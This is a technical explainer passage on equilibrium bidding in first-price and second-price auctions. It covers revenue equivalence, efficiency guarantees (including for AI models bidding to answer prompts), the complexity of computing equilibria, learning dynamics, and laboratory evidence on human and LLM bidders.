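The calculation is easier when all bidders are alike. Suppose there are n bidders, each with a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Guess that they all use the same strategy s, and that higher values lead to higher bids. A bidder with value v could submit the bid s(z) that somebody with value z would make. That bid wins if all n − 1 rivals have values below z, which happens with probability zⁿ⁻¹, so the expected gain is

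(v − s(z)) × zⁿ⁻¹

In equilibrium, the best choice of z must be v itself, because otherwise the bidder would gain by bidding as if it had a different value. The slope of this expression with respect to z must therefore be zero at z = v, which gives

(n − 1)vⁿ⁻¹ = [s(v)vⁿ⁻¹]′

where the prime denotes the slope with respect to v. The expression in brackets is zero when v is zero, so it must equal (n − 1)vⁿ/n. Dividing by vⁿ⁻¹ leaves

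s(v) = (n − 1)/n × v

With two bidders, each offers half their value, and with ten, each offers nine-tenths. Under other distributions of values, each bidder also offers what the highest rival value would be on average, given that it is below their own.

The calculation began with a guess, so the result still needs checking. With two bidders, the rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b in that range wins with probability 2b. A bidder with a value of 0.8 has an expected gain of (0.8 − b) × 2b, which is highest at b = 0.4, the bid the formula gives. Roughgarden and colleagues cite a proof that no other equilibrium exists when bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

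### The mistake of holding bids fixed

Suppose a seller has records from second-price auctions with two such bidders. The higher bid averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3, so a seller who assumes that bids will stay the same would expect first-price rules to double revenue. A seller with records from first-price auctions would make the opposite mistake. Bids there are half as high, so the second-highest averages only 1/6, and the seller would expect second-price rules to halve revenue.

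| Rule | Revenue if bids are truthful | Revenue if bids are half of value | Revenue in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Second-price | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The mistake matters less when there are more bidders. A seller who assumes that bidders will continue to bid truthfully overestimates first-price revenue by 100% with two bidders but by only 11% with ten.

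Levin's *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem* explains intuitively why the last column is the same for both rules. Suppose a bidder with value v submits its equilibrium bid, then learns that the item is worth slightly more to it, v + ε. Its payment depends only on bids already submitted, so it gains an extra ε if it wins. Revising the bid would add almost nothing, because the old bid was already very close to the best one. A bidder's expected profit therefore rises with its value at a rate equal to its chance of winning.

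With two bidders, a bidder with value v wins with probability v under any rule that gives the item to the bidder with the higher value. Adding up this probability over values from zero to v gives the bidder's expected profit, v²/2, which averages 1/6 per bidder. The item is worth 2/3 to the winner on average, and the two bidders together keep 1/3, so the seller gets the other 1/3.

This argument doesn't depend on how the rules set the price, so it also covers an auction in which losers pay their bids too. Bidders in that auction always pay what they bid, and the average payment must again be v²/2, so the equilibrium bid is v²/2. A bidder with a value of 0.8 would bid 0.32.

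Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved more generally that expected revenue depends only on who wins for each combination of values and on what bidders with the lowest possible values earn. The theorem compares equilibria, so it doesn't apply while bidders are still adjusting their bids.

The temporary jump in prices after some websites switched to first-price ad auctions suggests that this adjustment takes time. Goke and colleagues point out that rational bidders would have moved to the new equilibrium at once. In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers who used the exchange's own bidding software than for other advertisers, which suggests that this software shaded bids more. But under a second statistical method, which accounts better for earlier price trends, the jump after the last switch is not significant.

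### When first-price and second-price revenue differ

Revenue equivalence assumes that bidders are alike, are indifferent to risk and have independent values. In a lecture on the Nobel Prize website (2024), Milgrom includes it among famous economic theorems that rest on "deeply unrealistic assumptions". In *Auction Theory*, Klemperer surveys what happens when these assumptions fail.

If bidders differ, the two rules can select different winners and so raise different amounts. In the example of the $100 and $200 bidders, the first-price auction raises about $45.90 on average and the second-price auction $41.67, though other distributions can reverse the ranking. Assuming revenue equivalence would still be a much smaller error than assuming that bids stay the same under both rules, which would put first-price revenue at $108.33.

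Risk aversion makes the first-price auction more profitable for the seller than the second-price auction. In a first-price auction, a risk-averse bidder bids more, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning, while in a second-price auction truthful bidding is still best. Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 1, and their utility is the square root of their profit, so doubling the profit less than doubles the utility. Each then bids two-thirds of its value instead of the half it would bid if it were risk-neutral, and first-price revenue rises from 0.33 to 0.44.

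When bidders' values are related, a second-price auction tends to raise more revenue than a first-price auction. A bidder with a high value is then likely to face a rival with a high value too. In a second-price auction the rival's bid sets the price, so the price rises with the rival's value, while the winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid.

### How much value shading can destroy

Computer scientists measure the harm from shading with the price of anarchy, the worst-case ratio of the total value achieved in equilibrium to the highest total possible. They can often bound this ratio without solving for an equilibrium.

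Roughgarden and colleagues show that a first-price auction in equilibrium achieves at least half of the possible value on average. Let p be the winning bid in equilibrium. A bidder with value v could always bid v/2 instead. If that bid wins, the bidder gains v/2, and if it loses, p must be at least v/2. Either way, the gain is at least v/2 − p. In equilibrium, bidders must do at least this well on average, so together they gain at least V/2 − p, where V is the highest value. Bidders don't need to know who has the highest value, because bidding half of one's own value never loses money. Adding the seller's revenue, p, gives a total of at least V/2.

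A better choice of alternative bid raises this guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. It holds even when bidders' values are related, and no better guarantee is possible in that case. For independent values, Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient*, proved that the exact guarantee is 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%. In their worst case, everybody knows that one bidder values the item at, say, $100. This bidder faces many weaker rivals with values of up to about $73, each of whom rarely wins. The strong bidder never bids more than about $46, and so sometimes loses to one of them.

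Typical losses can be much smaller. In the example of the $100 and $200 bidders, the first-price auction achieves about 98% of the possible value.

### First-price auctions among AI agents

In October 2026, Trivedi and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied these guarantees to markets where AI models bid to answer users' prompts. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. A model's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus the cost of producing the answer.

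They argue that such markets often have a competitive floor, meaning that several models can answer most prompts almost as well as the best one. Suppose at least two bidders always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the average highest value. Competition between them keeps the winning bid at or above that level, and the auction achieves at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the possible value. If α is one-half, the guarantee rises from 63% to 82%.

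In practice, the floor will sometimes fail, for example on an unusual prompt that only one model can handle. If bidders reach 90% of the average highest value only nine times out of ten, two of them leave the guarantee at 63%, but four raise it to 74% and 16 raise it to 84%. A platform can also create a floor by entering a model of its own and bidding that model's full value.

Trivedi and colleagues also prove that Jin and Lu's 86.5% guarantee holds approximately when values are nearly independent. Models tend to do badly on the same hard prompts, so their values are correlated. But if all bidders can see how hard a prompt is, the remaining differences between models may be nearly independent.

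To test the guarantees, they simulated auctions with 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts, using records of which model had answered which prompt correctly. The auction achieved 99.2% of the possible value in a typical equilibrium. They also looked for bad equilibria by letting each bidder choose the most wasteful bid that cost it no more than 5% of its best possible profit, and the auction still achieved 98.8%. The guarantee for this market was 79.9%. Sending every prompt to the single best model would have achieved 78.1%.

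The next table shows four smaller markets of four models each, chosen so that the best available answers were about equally valuable. The losses shown were found in the search for bad equilibria.

| Bidders | Runner-up's value below winner's | Winner's shading | Maximum loss under the guarantee | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar general models | 7.7% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 0.4% |
| Four general models with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 27.4% | 1.2% |
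| One general model, three weaker niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 29.9% | 5.1% |
| Two general models, two weaker niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 27.9% | 0.8% |

One strong rival removes most of the loss. The wrong model wins only if bidders shade by different amounts, so heavy shading does not necessarily cause a large loss. For example, the winner shades more in the last market than in the second, but less value is lost.

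These results support first-price auctions for AI services only if the agents bid roughly according to the equilibrium. No live agents took part, and an algorithm computed the strategies of the simulated bidders, who know the distribution of their rivals' values for each type of prompt. The guarantees also concern total value, so a platform can't use them to predict its revenue.

### Other ways to predict bids

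A Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires a prior. An analyst who doesn't have one can instead assume that bidders know each other's values. If two bidders value an item at 10 and 8, the first should win a first-price auction and pay about 8. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-item Auctions*, show that the bidder with the higher value wins in every equilibrium of this kind and never pays less than the other's value.

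Package auctions are harder to predict in this way because they usually have many equilibria, as in the earlier core-selecting example with two local bidders and a global one. Bosshard and colleagues also point out that the global bidder's losing offer keeps the local bidders' payments up, but a global bidder that knew everyone's values would know it was going to lose and have no reason to bid. They think the assumption that bidders know each other's values may suit repeated auctions among familiar rivals, but not one-off spectrum sales, where companies work hard to keep their values secret.

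Another approach is to work out bidders' values from their past bids, as Alcobendas and Zeithammer did for display ads. With two bidders who each chose their best bid, the formula is

v = b + B(b)/B′(b)

where B(b) is the probability that the rival bids less than b, and B′(b) is the rate at which that probability rises with b. If the rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.6. To predict what this bidder would do in a second-price auction, the analyst can simply assume a truthful bid of 0.6, with no need to calculate an equilibrium.

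The data are less helpful if the new auction is also manipulable. Suppose the seller keeps the first-price rule but adds a reserve price of 0.5. Nobody has bid more than that before, so if the others bid as they did in the past, the best offer for any bidder with a value above 0.5 would be exactly 0.5. But if they all offered 0.5, they would tie, and each could do better by offering slightly more. In equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 0.8 offers about 0.56.

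Even a correct prior may not be enough, because bids also depend on what bidders know. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, therefore calculate limits that hold whatever the bidders know. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues' short introduction to that work, an item is worth the same to two bidders, and its value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Expected revenue in a first-price auction depends on their information:

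- If both know the value, or neither knows anything about it, they compete until no profit is left, and revenue averages 0.50.
- If only one knows the value, that bidder offers half of it, the other picks a bid at random between 0 and 0.5, and revenue averages 0.33.
- If each has an independent clue, and the value equals the higher of the two clues, each offers a third of its own clue and revenue averages 0.17.

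No equilibrium raises less than 0.17. If winning bids were any lower, a bidder would gain by raising all its low bids. An analyst who knew the prior but guessed wrongly about the bidders' information could therefore be wrong by a factor of three, but the lower limit would still hold. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) uses similar reasoning to infer values from bids.

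The second-price auction has no such lower limit. If one bidder bids more than the item could be worth and the other bids zero, neither can gain by changing its bid, and the seller earns nothing. We don't expect this outcome, because the second bidder has nothing to lose by bidding truthfully. In a strategy-proof auction, we therefore predict bids from the dominant strategy, since equilibrium alone doesn't rule out outcomes like this one.

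Bergemann and colleagues still assume that bidders make the best use of what they know. Bidding software may satisfy only a weaker condition called no regret, which means that no single bid, used every time, would have earned more over the long run. In an example from Zhang's *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026), an item has the same value to two bidders, either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both know the value. Fully rational bidders would push the price up to that value, so revenue would average 0.50.

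But two programs could settle on offering 0 when the item is worthless and 1/3 when it is worth 1. Revenue would then average only 0.17, and each program would earn an average of 0.17. A program that always offered slightly more than 1/3 would win every time, but it would overpay for worthless items, and its average profit would be no higher. It would earn more by raising its bid only when the item is worth 1, but the no-regret condition doesn't cover that option.

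Zhang proves that a first-price auction still guarantees the seller some revenue from such programs. This guarantee is lower than Bergemann and colleagues' limit, but the difference disappears as the number of bidders grows. The 63% guarantee on total value also holds for no-regret bidders, according to Roughgarden and colleagues, so it is more robust than a revenue forecast based on a particular equilibrium.

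### When equilibrium analysis isn't needed

Pieroth and Sandholm's word "required" is too strong for several common tasks. An advertiser choosing its own bid in a stable market can estimate its chances of winning from last week's auctions, as Verizon Media's software did. A seller that keeps its auction rules unchanged can forecast next month's bids from this month's. In large uniform-price auctions, truthful bidding is a good approximation if every bidder is small. A regulator who only wants to know whether a first-price auction could waste most of an item's value can rely on the 63% guarantee, which uses the idea of equilibrium but doesn't require anyone to find one.

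The case for calculating an equilibrium is strongest when a seller is considering a new manipulable format, expects only a few large bidders and has no comparable bids to study, as in a country's first package auction of spectrum. The seller then needs to predict how bidders will respond to the rules and to one another, and Bayes-Nash equilibrium gives a definite prediction.

But that answer can depend heavily on the prior. In an example from Jin and Lu, one bidder's value for an item is publicly known, and the rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. If the known value is $200, that bidder can offer $100 and always win. If it is $100, every equilibrium involves random bidding. In one of them, the bidder picks an offer between $50 and $75 at random, and a rival who values the item at only $75 wins 55% of the time.

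## Whether equilibria can be computed and checked

When bidders are alike, finding a first-price equilibrium takes a few lines of algebra, because they all use the same unknown strategy. When they differ, each unknown strategy depends on another. With two different bidders, the earlier formula for inferring a value from a bid becomes a pair of equations:

v₁(b) = b + B₂(b)/B₂′(b)

v₂(b) = b + B₁(b)/B₁′(b)

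Here vᵢ(b) is the value at which bidder i bids b, and Bᵢ(b) is the probability that bidder i bids less than b. This probability depends on vᵢ(b) and the prior, so both unknowns appear in both equations. A formula exists for bidders like the earlier pair, whose values are spread evenly up to $100 and $200, but not for priors in general. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, 2024) notes that we also usually lack formulas when values are interdependent, when several items are for sale, or when bidders care about more than profit. Standard numerical methods for such equations tend to be unstable.

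The few known formulas for equilibria in package auctions mostly cover the small example with two local bidders and a global one. Bosshard and colleagues note that nobody has proved that an exact equilibrium exists for package auctions in general.

The usual bidding formula can fail even in a simple auction if bids must be in fixed increments. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 but can bid only 0, 0.25 or 0.5. In equilibrium, they bid 0 if their value is below one-third and 0.25 if it is higher. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.25, while the usual formula gives 0.4.

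If values also come in steps, there may be no equilibrium without random bidding. *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, 2026) gives an example with two bidders. With the paper's figures multiplied by ten, each bidder values the item at 10 with probability one-third and at 0 otherwise. The possible bids are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a coin toss settles ties. A bidder who values the item at 0 bids 0. The table shows the expected gain for a bidder who values the item at 10, depending on what the rival would bid if they also valued the item at 10.

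| Rival's bid if its value is 10 | Gain from bidding 1 | Gain from bidding 2 | Gain from bidding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.50 | 8.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 6.67 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 5.83 |

The best reply to a bid of 1 is 2, the best reply to 2 is 3, and the best reply to 3 is 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, bidders with a value of 10 bid 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13. Each bid earns 6.46 on average, so no bidder can gain by switching.

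### How hard the problem is

Computer scientists call a method fast if the time it needs to solve any case of a problem grows no faster than a polynomial of the problem's size. Many equilibrium problems belong to a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution that can be reached by following a path from a known starting point. Each step is quick to compute, but the path may be far too long to follow in practice. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game is PPAD-complete. Researchers widely believe that no fast method exists for PPAD-complete problems, partly because one would break certain cryptographic assumptions, but nobody has proved this.

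*On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction can be PPAD-complete. Finding an exact equilibrium, which can involve irrational numbers, belongs to another class of hard problems, FIXP. The proof uses continuous values, a fixed set of possible bids and many bidders. The paper also gives a fast algorithm for cases where the number of bidders and bids is fixed and the priors are piecewise polynomial.

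Their hardness result also assumes subjective priors, meaning that two bidders may hold different beliefs about a third. Most auction theory assumes that everyone shares one prior, so researchers have tried to remove this assumption:

- Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions*, kept subjective priors but studied values that come in steps. Deciding whether an equilibrium without random bidding exists is NP-complete, so it is as hard as many famous scheduling and routing problems. An equilibrium with random bidding always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.
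- Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, gave all bidders the same prior but allowed any correlation between values. Deciding whether an equilibrium without random bidding exists is still NP-hard.
- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, proved in October that finding an equilibrium with random bidding is PPAD-complete in that setting too, even with only three possible bids.

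Chen and colleagues' proof encodes circuits in auctions. They set up small auctions among overlapping groups of bidders, designed so that in equilibrium one bidder's probability of bidding high equals another's, the sum of two others', or 1 minus another's. Finding an equilibrium therefore solves any circuit built from these operations, a problem already known to be PPAD-complete. They then convert the small auctions into a single auction with correlated values.

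These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that an ordinary auction with a few bidders is hard to solve. Chen and colleagues also describe the most basic case, with independent values and a shared prior, as "wide open".

When the bidders are also all alike, the problem is easy. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, July 2026) gives the first fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium when values are drawn independently from the same continuous prior and bids come in increments. The algorithm describes a strategy by its jump points, the values at which a bidder moves up to the next bid. It guesses what a bidder with the highest possible value gains in equilibrium, then works out the jump points from highest to lowest.

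In the example with bids of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, suppose the algorithm guesses that a bidder with a value of 1 gains 0.6 on average. Bidding 0.5 would gain that bidder at most 0.5, so nobody uses that bid. A bid of 0.25 gains 0.6 only if it wins 80% of the time, which puts the jump from 0 to 0.25 at a value of 0.6. The same reasoning at the next step leaves bidders with values below one-third with no bid, so the guess was too high. The algorithm tries a lower guess and keeps halving the range until it reaches 0.5, which puts the jump at one-third. Each halving doubles the precision of the guess, so high accuracy takes little extra work.

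### Iterated best response

For other auctions, researchers use methods that often work but have weaker guarantees. The simplest is iterated best response. It starts with any set of strategies, calculates each bidder's best reply to the others, adjusts the strategies toward those replies, and repeats until nobody can gain much by changing. To keep the computation manageable, programs usually consider only simple strategies, such as bidding a fixed percentage of one's value.

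Bosshard and colleagues warn that this can lead to a "false precision problem". If a program allows only bids of zero, it immediately finds an equilibrium and reports an error of zero, because no allowed change would help any bidder. That error doesn't measure what bidders could gain in the real auction, where anyone could win by bidding a cent.

The computation has two phases. The search phase uses shortcuts to find promising strategies quickly. The verification phase then measures how much a bidder could gain by switching to any other bid, including those that the search ignored. Because a computer can check only a finite number of values, verification also requires a limit on the possible gain at values in between.

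Suppose a rival bids half its value, and the program has checked the values 0.8 and 0.9. The best possible expected gains there are 0.32 and 0.405. For any fixed bid, a bidder's expected gain rises in a straight line with its value, at a rate equal to its chance of winning. The best possible gain at each value is the highest of these lines, so it curves upwards and stays below the straight line joining the two checked points. At 0.85, it can be at most 0.3625. A bidder who offers 0.4 at that value gains 0.36, so another bid could add at most 0.0025. This argument requires independent values, because otherwise a change in a bidder's value would also change the odds of winning with a given bid.

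Bosshard and colleagues tested the method on the auction with two local bidders and a global one, for which exact formulas exist. The search converged consistently, and with enough computing time, the estimated error and the proven limit approached each other. They also found accurate approximate equilibria for first-price and VCG-nearest payments in an auction with six bidders and eight items, larger than any that earlier algorithms could handle. Bünz and colleagues used this kind of solver in their search for better core-selecting rules. Pieroth and Sandholm point out a gap in the guarantee, which treats the estimated gains and best replies as exact, although the program estimates the gains from random samples and finds the best replies through a limited search.

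### Fictitious play

Replying only to a rival's latest strategy can send bidders in circles, as in Heymann's example. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each bidder replies to the average of its rivals' past behaviour instead. If γₖ is the average strategy at step k and bₖ is the best reply to it, the next average is

γₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/(k + 1)) γₖ + bₖ/(k + 1)

Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria*, tested fictitious play on first-price auctions with correlated values, for which they consider existing methods unsatisfactory. In one test, a coin toss determined whether two bidders both drew their values from between 0 and 2/3 or from between 1/3 and 1. The method reached an ε of 0.000012, which means that a bidder for an item worth up to $1,000 could gain only about a cent by changing strategy. The error was also small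 in 20 randomly generated auctions.

To get these results, they had to change the rule for ties so that nobody receives the item when the highest bids are equal. Heymann gives an example in which fictitious play never settles under the usual rule. The share of bids at 3 swings between 29% and 71%, although in equilibrium it is 46%. Each full cycle ends after six times as many rounds as the one before, so running the program for longer doesn't help.

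Heymann proves that fictitious play converges under the modified tie rule for two bidders who are alike and have independent values. The equilibrium it finds is for an auction slightly different from the original. In the example, that equilibrium puts 25% of bids at 1, 32% at 2 and 43% at 3. A bidder with a value of 10 who used this strategy in the original auction could gain about 0.05 by changing their bid. The discrepancy usually shrinks as the bidding increments get smaller.

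No known method is guaranteed to converge for auctions with correlated values, but researchers can measure the error afterwards. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) uses fictitious play to study takeover bids for a company that is worth the same to every bidder. It reports that the bidders' possible gains from deviating added up to less than 0.01 in every case and about 0.0001 in most. Trivedi and colleagues used a version of fictitious play for their simulated auctions among language models. Their bidders chose only from a restricted family of strategies, so the warning about false precision also applies to their equilibria.

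### Gradient learning

Gradient learning replaces full best replies with small improvements. In one version, a neural network turns each value into a bid, and the program adjusts the network to earn more in simulated auctions. In another, the program divides values and bids into steps and gives each value a set of probabilities over the possible bids. Each round has three parts:

1. Calculate the expected gain from every bid, given the rivals' current strategies.
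2. Increase the probability of bids with above-average gains and reduce the others.
3. Correct the probabilities so that none is negative and they add up to one.

Bichler and colleagues report that gradient methods have reached equilibrium in a wide range of auctions, including some with interdependent values and several items. This is surprising, because in many other games these methods cycle or behave chaotically. They looked for an explanation in two standard conditions that guarantee convergence. One is monotonicity, a generalisation of convexity. The other is the Minty condition, which roughly requires that, from any starting point, the direction of improvement is at least partly towards the equilibrium.

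They proved that the first-price auction meets neither condition, even in the textbook case with identical bidders and independent values. The second-price auction meets only the Minty condition. They also showed that if gradient learning settles on strategies in which bids rise steadily with value, those strategies are the equilibrium. In their numerical tests, the learning always settled, whatever the starting point.

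Heymann's example shows that convergence can fail when there are few values and bids. Suppose bidders with a value of 10 start by bidding 1, 2 and 3 equally often. These bids then earn 6.50, 6.67 and 6.61, so gradient learning mainly shifts probability from 1 to 2. But 2 is the least frequent of these bids in equilibrium, and this step moves the bidders further from equilibrium.

### What no-regret theory leaves unexplained

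Gradient learning with suitable step sizes satisfies the no-regret condition described earlier. If every bidder satisfies the condition, their average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In first-price auctions, that equilibrium can be far from the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, as in the earlier example of two programs that kept their offers low.

In a symmetric first-price auction with independent values, if the prior always makes lower values more common than higher ones, every coarse correlated equilibrium is essentially the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. If higher values are more common, some coarse correlated equilibria can remain far from it, however small the bidding increments. Gradient learning tends to find the Bayes-Nash equilibrium in these cases too, so the no-regret condition alone cannot explain why it does.

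*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. The no-regret condition rules out profit only from switching to a single fixed bid. A stricter condition would also rule out profit from conditional switches, such as bidding 0.4 whenever one would otherwise have bid 0.3. Gradient learning rules out profit from only some conditional switches, roughly those that work in both directions. If such a switch moves some share of 0.3 bids to 0.4, it must also move the same share of 0.4 bids to 0.3, apart from any general shift towards particular bids.

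Bürgermeister and colleagues call an outcome in which no such switch is profitable a semicoarse correlated equilibrium. They prove that the average behaviour of gradient learners always approaches the set of these equilibria, a subset of the outcomes that no-regret theory allows. They then use linear programming to find the member of the set furthest from the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. In the main example, two bidders have values between 0 and 1, with higher values more common, and bid two-thirds of their value in equilibrium. The average squared distance from these bids was at most about 1/(10ξ), where ξ is the number of steps into which the program divides values and bids. With 20 steps, bids could be about 0.07 away from equilibrium on average, but the distance shrank as the steps got smaller.

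The evidence that the set shrinks is numerical, and calculations become slow beyond about 30 steps. The set shrinks only slowly when high values are much more common than low ones, or when bidders nearly know each other's values. The theorem also assumes that programs calculate their expected gains exactly, but real programs estimate them from samples.

Researchers can prove more when bidders know each other's values. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) shows that if the two bidders with the highest values use gradient learning, average revenue ends up no more than two bidding increments below the second-highest value. The other bidders can do anything except bid above their values. For example, if two bidders value an item at $10 and $8 and bids are in cents, the average price approaches $8, the same as in a second-price auction. There is no comparable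 proof yet for bidders who don't know each other's values.

### Checking strategies from samples

Because solvers can fail, it is useful to be able to check strategies regardless of where they came from. Pieroth and Sandholm do this with samples, so they need no formula for the prior or the strategies. Their method works like this:

1. Draw many sets of values from the prior and convert them into bids using the strategies, or use observed bids directly.
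2. For each bidder and each value, calculate the average gain from every bid on a finite grid, using the sampled bids of rivals.
3. Compare the best of these with the gain from the bidder's current strategy.
4. Add a margin for sampling error and for better bids that may lie between the grid points.

The margin in the last step is the hard part, because a tiny change in a bid can turn a loss into a win. Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.8 and bids 0.5, while the rival always bids 0.405. A search over a grid with bids 0.1 apart finds no improvement, because 0.4 loses and 0.5 is the lowest winning bid on the grid. But a bid just above 0.405 would gain almost 0.395 instead of 0.3.

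If the rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the problem nearly disappears. Raising a bid by 0.01 changes the result against only 2% of them, so a grid with bids 0.01 apart can't miss much. Pieroth and Sandholm use a measure called dispersion to limit how many of these sudden changes can occur within any short stretch of the grid. They prove that the samples are likely to be dispersed enough if the prior doesn't concentrate values too heavily and bids rise neither too slowly nor too quickly with value. In a first-price auction, the margin for error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

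When values are interdependent, a bidder's own value carries information about its rivals' values, so the check should use only samples in which the bidder has that exact value. But when values are continuous, no two samples share exactly the same value. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore group similar values, such as those between 0.80 and 0.81, and add a further margin for how much the rivals' values can vary within a group.

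The guarantee limits the possible gain at every value a bidder might have when values are independent, but only the average gain when they are interdependent. It holds with high probability and covers first-price, discriminatory, uniform-price and first-price package auctions. Earlier methods based on sampling could check only truthful bidding with independent values. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues claimed a result for interdependent values, but withdrew it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out an error.

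A small ε guarantees that no bidder can gain much by changing only their own strategy, but bids may still differ noticeably from those in an exact equilibrium. If a rival bids half its value, a bidder with a value of 0.8 makes an expected profit of 0.32 by bidding 0.4 and 0.315 by bidding 0.45. Bidding 12.5% too high therefore reduces expected profit by less than 2%. The check also can't show whether the auction has other equilibria, and it depends on samples from the right prior.

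### Designing an auction around its equilibrium

A seller who can compute equilibria can also search for auction rules that lead to good ones. Designers usually avoid this search by considering only truthful auctions. In theory, this restriction often doesn't lead to worse outcomes, because the seller could ask bidders for their true values and then submit each bidder's equilibrium bid for them. But a seller may want to keep a familiar first-price rule, and the argument can fail when bidders face constraints such as limited budgets.

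In *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026) search for high-revenue auctions that are not strategy-proof. In these auctions, winners pay their own bids, and neural networks decide which bidder, if any, gets each item. Their algorithm repeatedly solves for the bidders' equilibrium and then adjusts the networks slightly to raise revenue.

Each adjustment must account for how bidders will respond. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a seller considers adding a reserve price of 0.1 to a first-price auction. If bids stayed at half of value, revenue would fall from 0.333 to 0.331 because the item would sometimes go unsold. In the new equilibrium, bidders offer slightly more, and revenue rises to 0.342. A program that ignored this response would move the reserve price in the wrong direction.

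Calculating the response directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation when there are many bidders. Ho and colleagues avoid computing them by solving a second version of the game in which bidders also give a little weight to the seller's revenue. The program uses the difference between the two equilibria to adjust the rules. The table compares the revenue of the resulting auctions with that of truthful ones.

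| Setting | Best truthful auction available | Auction found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar bidders, one item | 0.417 | 0.404 |
| One stronger and one weaker bidder, one item | 0.453 | 0.435 |
| Two similar bidders, two items | 0.878 | 0.842 |

The program comes within 3% to 4% of the truthful auctions' revenue, but an ordinary first-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5 would already raise 0.417 in the first setting. The method would be more valuable for auctions with several items, where nobody has a formula for the best rules.

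Ho and colleagues' main convergence proof assumes that the bidders' game is strongly monotone, a stricter version of the condition that Bichler and colleagues showed does not hold in first-price auctions. For auctions, Ho and colleagues assume only that strong monotonicity holds near each equilibrium. They start from a first-price auction and change the rules in small steps so that the program can track the equilibrium as it changes. This method may find a local equilibrium, in which no small change of strategy helps a bidder but a large one might, so the strategies would still need an independent check.

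## Whether people and software bid as equilibrium predicts

In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell each person what winning is worth to them and pay them their profit in cash. The experimenter can then calculate the equilibrium bids and compare them with the actual bids. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran auctions of this kind with business and economics students at the University of Houston. Values were equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $28.30, and each auction had five or ten bidders. After every round, the students saw all the bids and each bidder's value.

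The table compares the students' bids with the theoretical ones. In the second-price auction, the theoretical bid is the student's true value. In the first-price auction, it is four-fifths of that value with five bidders and nine-tenths with ten, assuming risk-neutral bidders. A bid within five cents of the theoretical bid counts as a match.

| | Below theory | Match | Above theory |
|---|---|---|---|
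| First-price, 5 bidders | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| First-price, 10 bidders | 36% | 3% | 61% |
| Second-price, 5 bidders | 6% | 27% | 67% |
| Second-price, 10 bidders | 10% | 33% | 58% |

Most bids were too high under both rules, but the students responded to the rules in the direction theory predicts. About nine in ten first-price bids were below value, compared with fewer than one in ten second-price bids. Some students bid in a small and a large market at the same time, with the same value in both. Under first-price rules, all ten bid more on average in the larger market. Under second-price rules, where the number of rivals shouldn't matter, most changed their bids by no more than five cents between markets.

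To compare the size of the errors, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, which they updated in September 2026, calculate

100 × E|b − b*| / E[b*]

where b is the actual bid and b* the theoretical one. Kagel and Levin's students deviated by 24.8% on average in first-price auctions and by 5.6% in second-price auctions. These figures are approximate. Shah and colleagues didn't have the original bids, so they simulated bids that fitted the published summary statistics. They rely only on the ranking of the formats, which held in all 2,000 of their checks.

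A large error in a first-price auction can cost the bidder very little. Suppose a student values the item at $20 and has four rivals who all bid their equilibrium amounts. The equilibrium bid of $16 earns the student $1.00 on average and a bid of $17 earns $0.95, so the student has little reason to correct a bid that is a dollar too high. But if everybody bids a dollar too much, the seller's revenue is a dollar higher than equilibrium predicts, so equilibrium can predict the price badly even when it describes bidders' incentives well.

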